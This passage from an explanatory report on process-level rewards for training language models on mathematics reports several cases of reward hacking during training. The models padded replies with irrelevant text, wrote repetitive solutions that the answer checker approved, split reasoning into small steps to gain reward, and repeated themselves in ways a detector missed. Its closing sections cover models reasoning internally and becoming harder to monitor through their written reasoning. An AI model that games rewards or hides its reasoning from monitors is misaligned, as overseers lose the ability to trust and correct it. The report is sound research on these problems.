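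Training on sums collapsed at step 25. Training on minimums stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but around step 270 the model began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The step scorer had learned from human correctness labels, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so these labels can reward a harmless step that does not advance the solution. Using value labels instead can reward a false step that leads to the right answer.

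Supplying true answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented the empty replies and gave the best average results for all three base models. For the main 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the average over five tests was 53.3%, against 48.3% with true answers alone for every problem. Nearly all of that gain came from one test, on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four rose by 0.6 points.

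True answers did not prevent a different kind of collapse. In a run that combined them with step scores of doubled weight, the answer checker began approving some long, highly repetitive solutions at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The step scorer also missed the repetition, because its training data contained no examples of it. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions a reward of zero, but the model then repeated itself in ways their detector missed. An overseer therefore needs to check the quality of solutions with approved answers as well as those with rejected ones.

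Conditional reward modelling, the method from *Linking Process to Outcome*, removes the incentive for padding in another way. Its scorer estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ makes the right answer unreachable, given that it was still reachable before. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t),$$

which is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, two other step scorers gave rising rewards as the model's text became repetitive and its accuracy fell, while training with this reward remained stable. Without using any true answers during this training, the model reached 77.8% on a set of competition problems, against 76.2% for training on true answers.

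The method does not address soundness, because it assumes that a solution with a correct answer never entered a wrong state. So when the reward model learns from a solution that starts with D and recovers, it treats the false total as a good step. The same holds for E.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Another approach uses the step scorer only to locate the first error. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of failed solutions began with at least one correct step, and that on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. Their method, VPPO, gives a correct answer a reward of 1, as usual. In a failed solution, it gives the text before the first error a reward of 0.5 and the rest nothing.

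This can separate C from D. With a perfect error detector, the first step of C earns 1 in the 60% of solutions that succeed and 0.5 in the rest, an average of 0.80. The first step of D earns nothing when the solution fails, so its average is 0.60. If both texts have the value $v$, the gap is

$$0.5\,(1-v),$$

which shrinks to 0.025 at a value of 0.95. The better the policy gets at repairing its errors, the less this reward discourages them, because every solution with a correct answer still earns the full reward.

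Liu and colleagues found that the model also exploited this reward by cutting its reasoning into many small steps, so that more text came before the first error. They therefore withheld the reward from the last part of the correct text, a stretch as long as the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but it can remove the reward altogether when an error comes early. After C, the most likely error is in the next step. If that error occurs, no text is left to reward, because the pencil question is longer than C's first step, and C and D again earn the same.

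VPPO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics tests by 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO for three models. Liu and colleagues also report that, when continuing from the correct part of a failed attempt, the model solved 8 of 30 competition problems on which all 32 earlier attempts had failed. Each problem could have up to 32 such openings with 32 continuations each, so some of these successes may reflect the larger number of attempts.

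To discourage errors in solutions that reach the correct answer, the reward has to depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. Mang and colleagues did this by training a reward model to grade whole solutions against a list of criteria for each problem. Compared with training on final answers, this cut miracle steps by 71% and raised the share of competition problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts from 27% to 63%. The model found a correct answer to 84% of the problems, so it still solved some of them only with unsound reasoning.

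### When the overseer can't see all the reasoning

So far, the overseer has been able to read the full text. For a fixed model with fixed settings and no other memory, the full text determines the probabilities of the next step, and therefore the value. A summary doesn't determine the value, because texts with different values can share the same summary. For example, "The solver works out the number of pencils" could summarise A, B, D or E, whose values range from 0.60 to 0.80. Summarising therefore groups texts in a way that someone else has chosen, and the overseer can't see how much the values vary within a group.

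Overseers outside the AI companies often face this situation. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the raw reasoning, and that Anthropic omits the reasoning of some models by default.

Missing text affects value labels and correctness labels differently. If the provider lets the overseer restart the model from the hidden full text, rollouts still give unbiased value estimates, even though the overseer can't read the text. If the overseer gives the model a summary instead, the rollouts estimate the value of the summary, which may differ from that of the original. In both cases, a checker can't judge the correctness of steps it hasn't seen.

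Even a complete record may leave out some of the reasoning, because a model can work out part of a problem without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without written steps when their underlying language model predicts text better. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

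The UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar trend from pre-release tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested before was about 6 minutes.

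Unwritten reasoning does not bias rollouts, since the model can do the same internal work each time it continues from the same text. But it makes value a less reliable sign of whether the written steps are correct. A model that can solve the pencil problem internally may write D's false total of 350 and still answer $130.50. As the model gets better at this, the value of D approaches that of A and the penalty for the error disappears. If written errors never affect the model's answer, every step before the answer, true or false, gets a credit near zero, as it would for an optimal solver.
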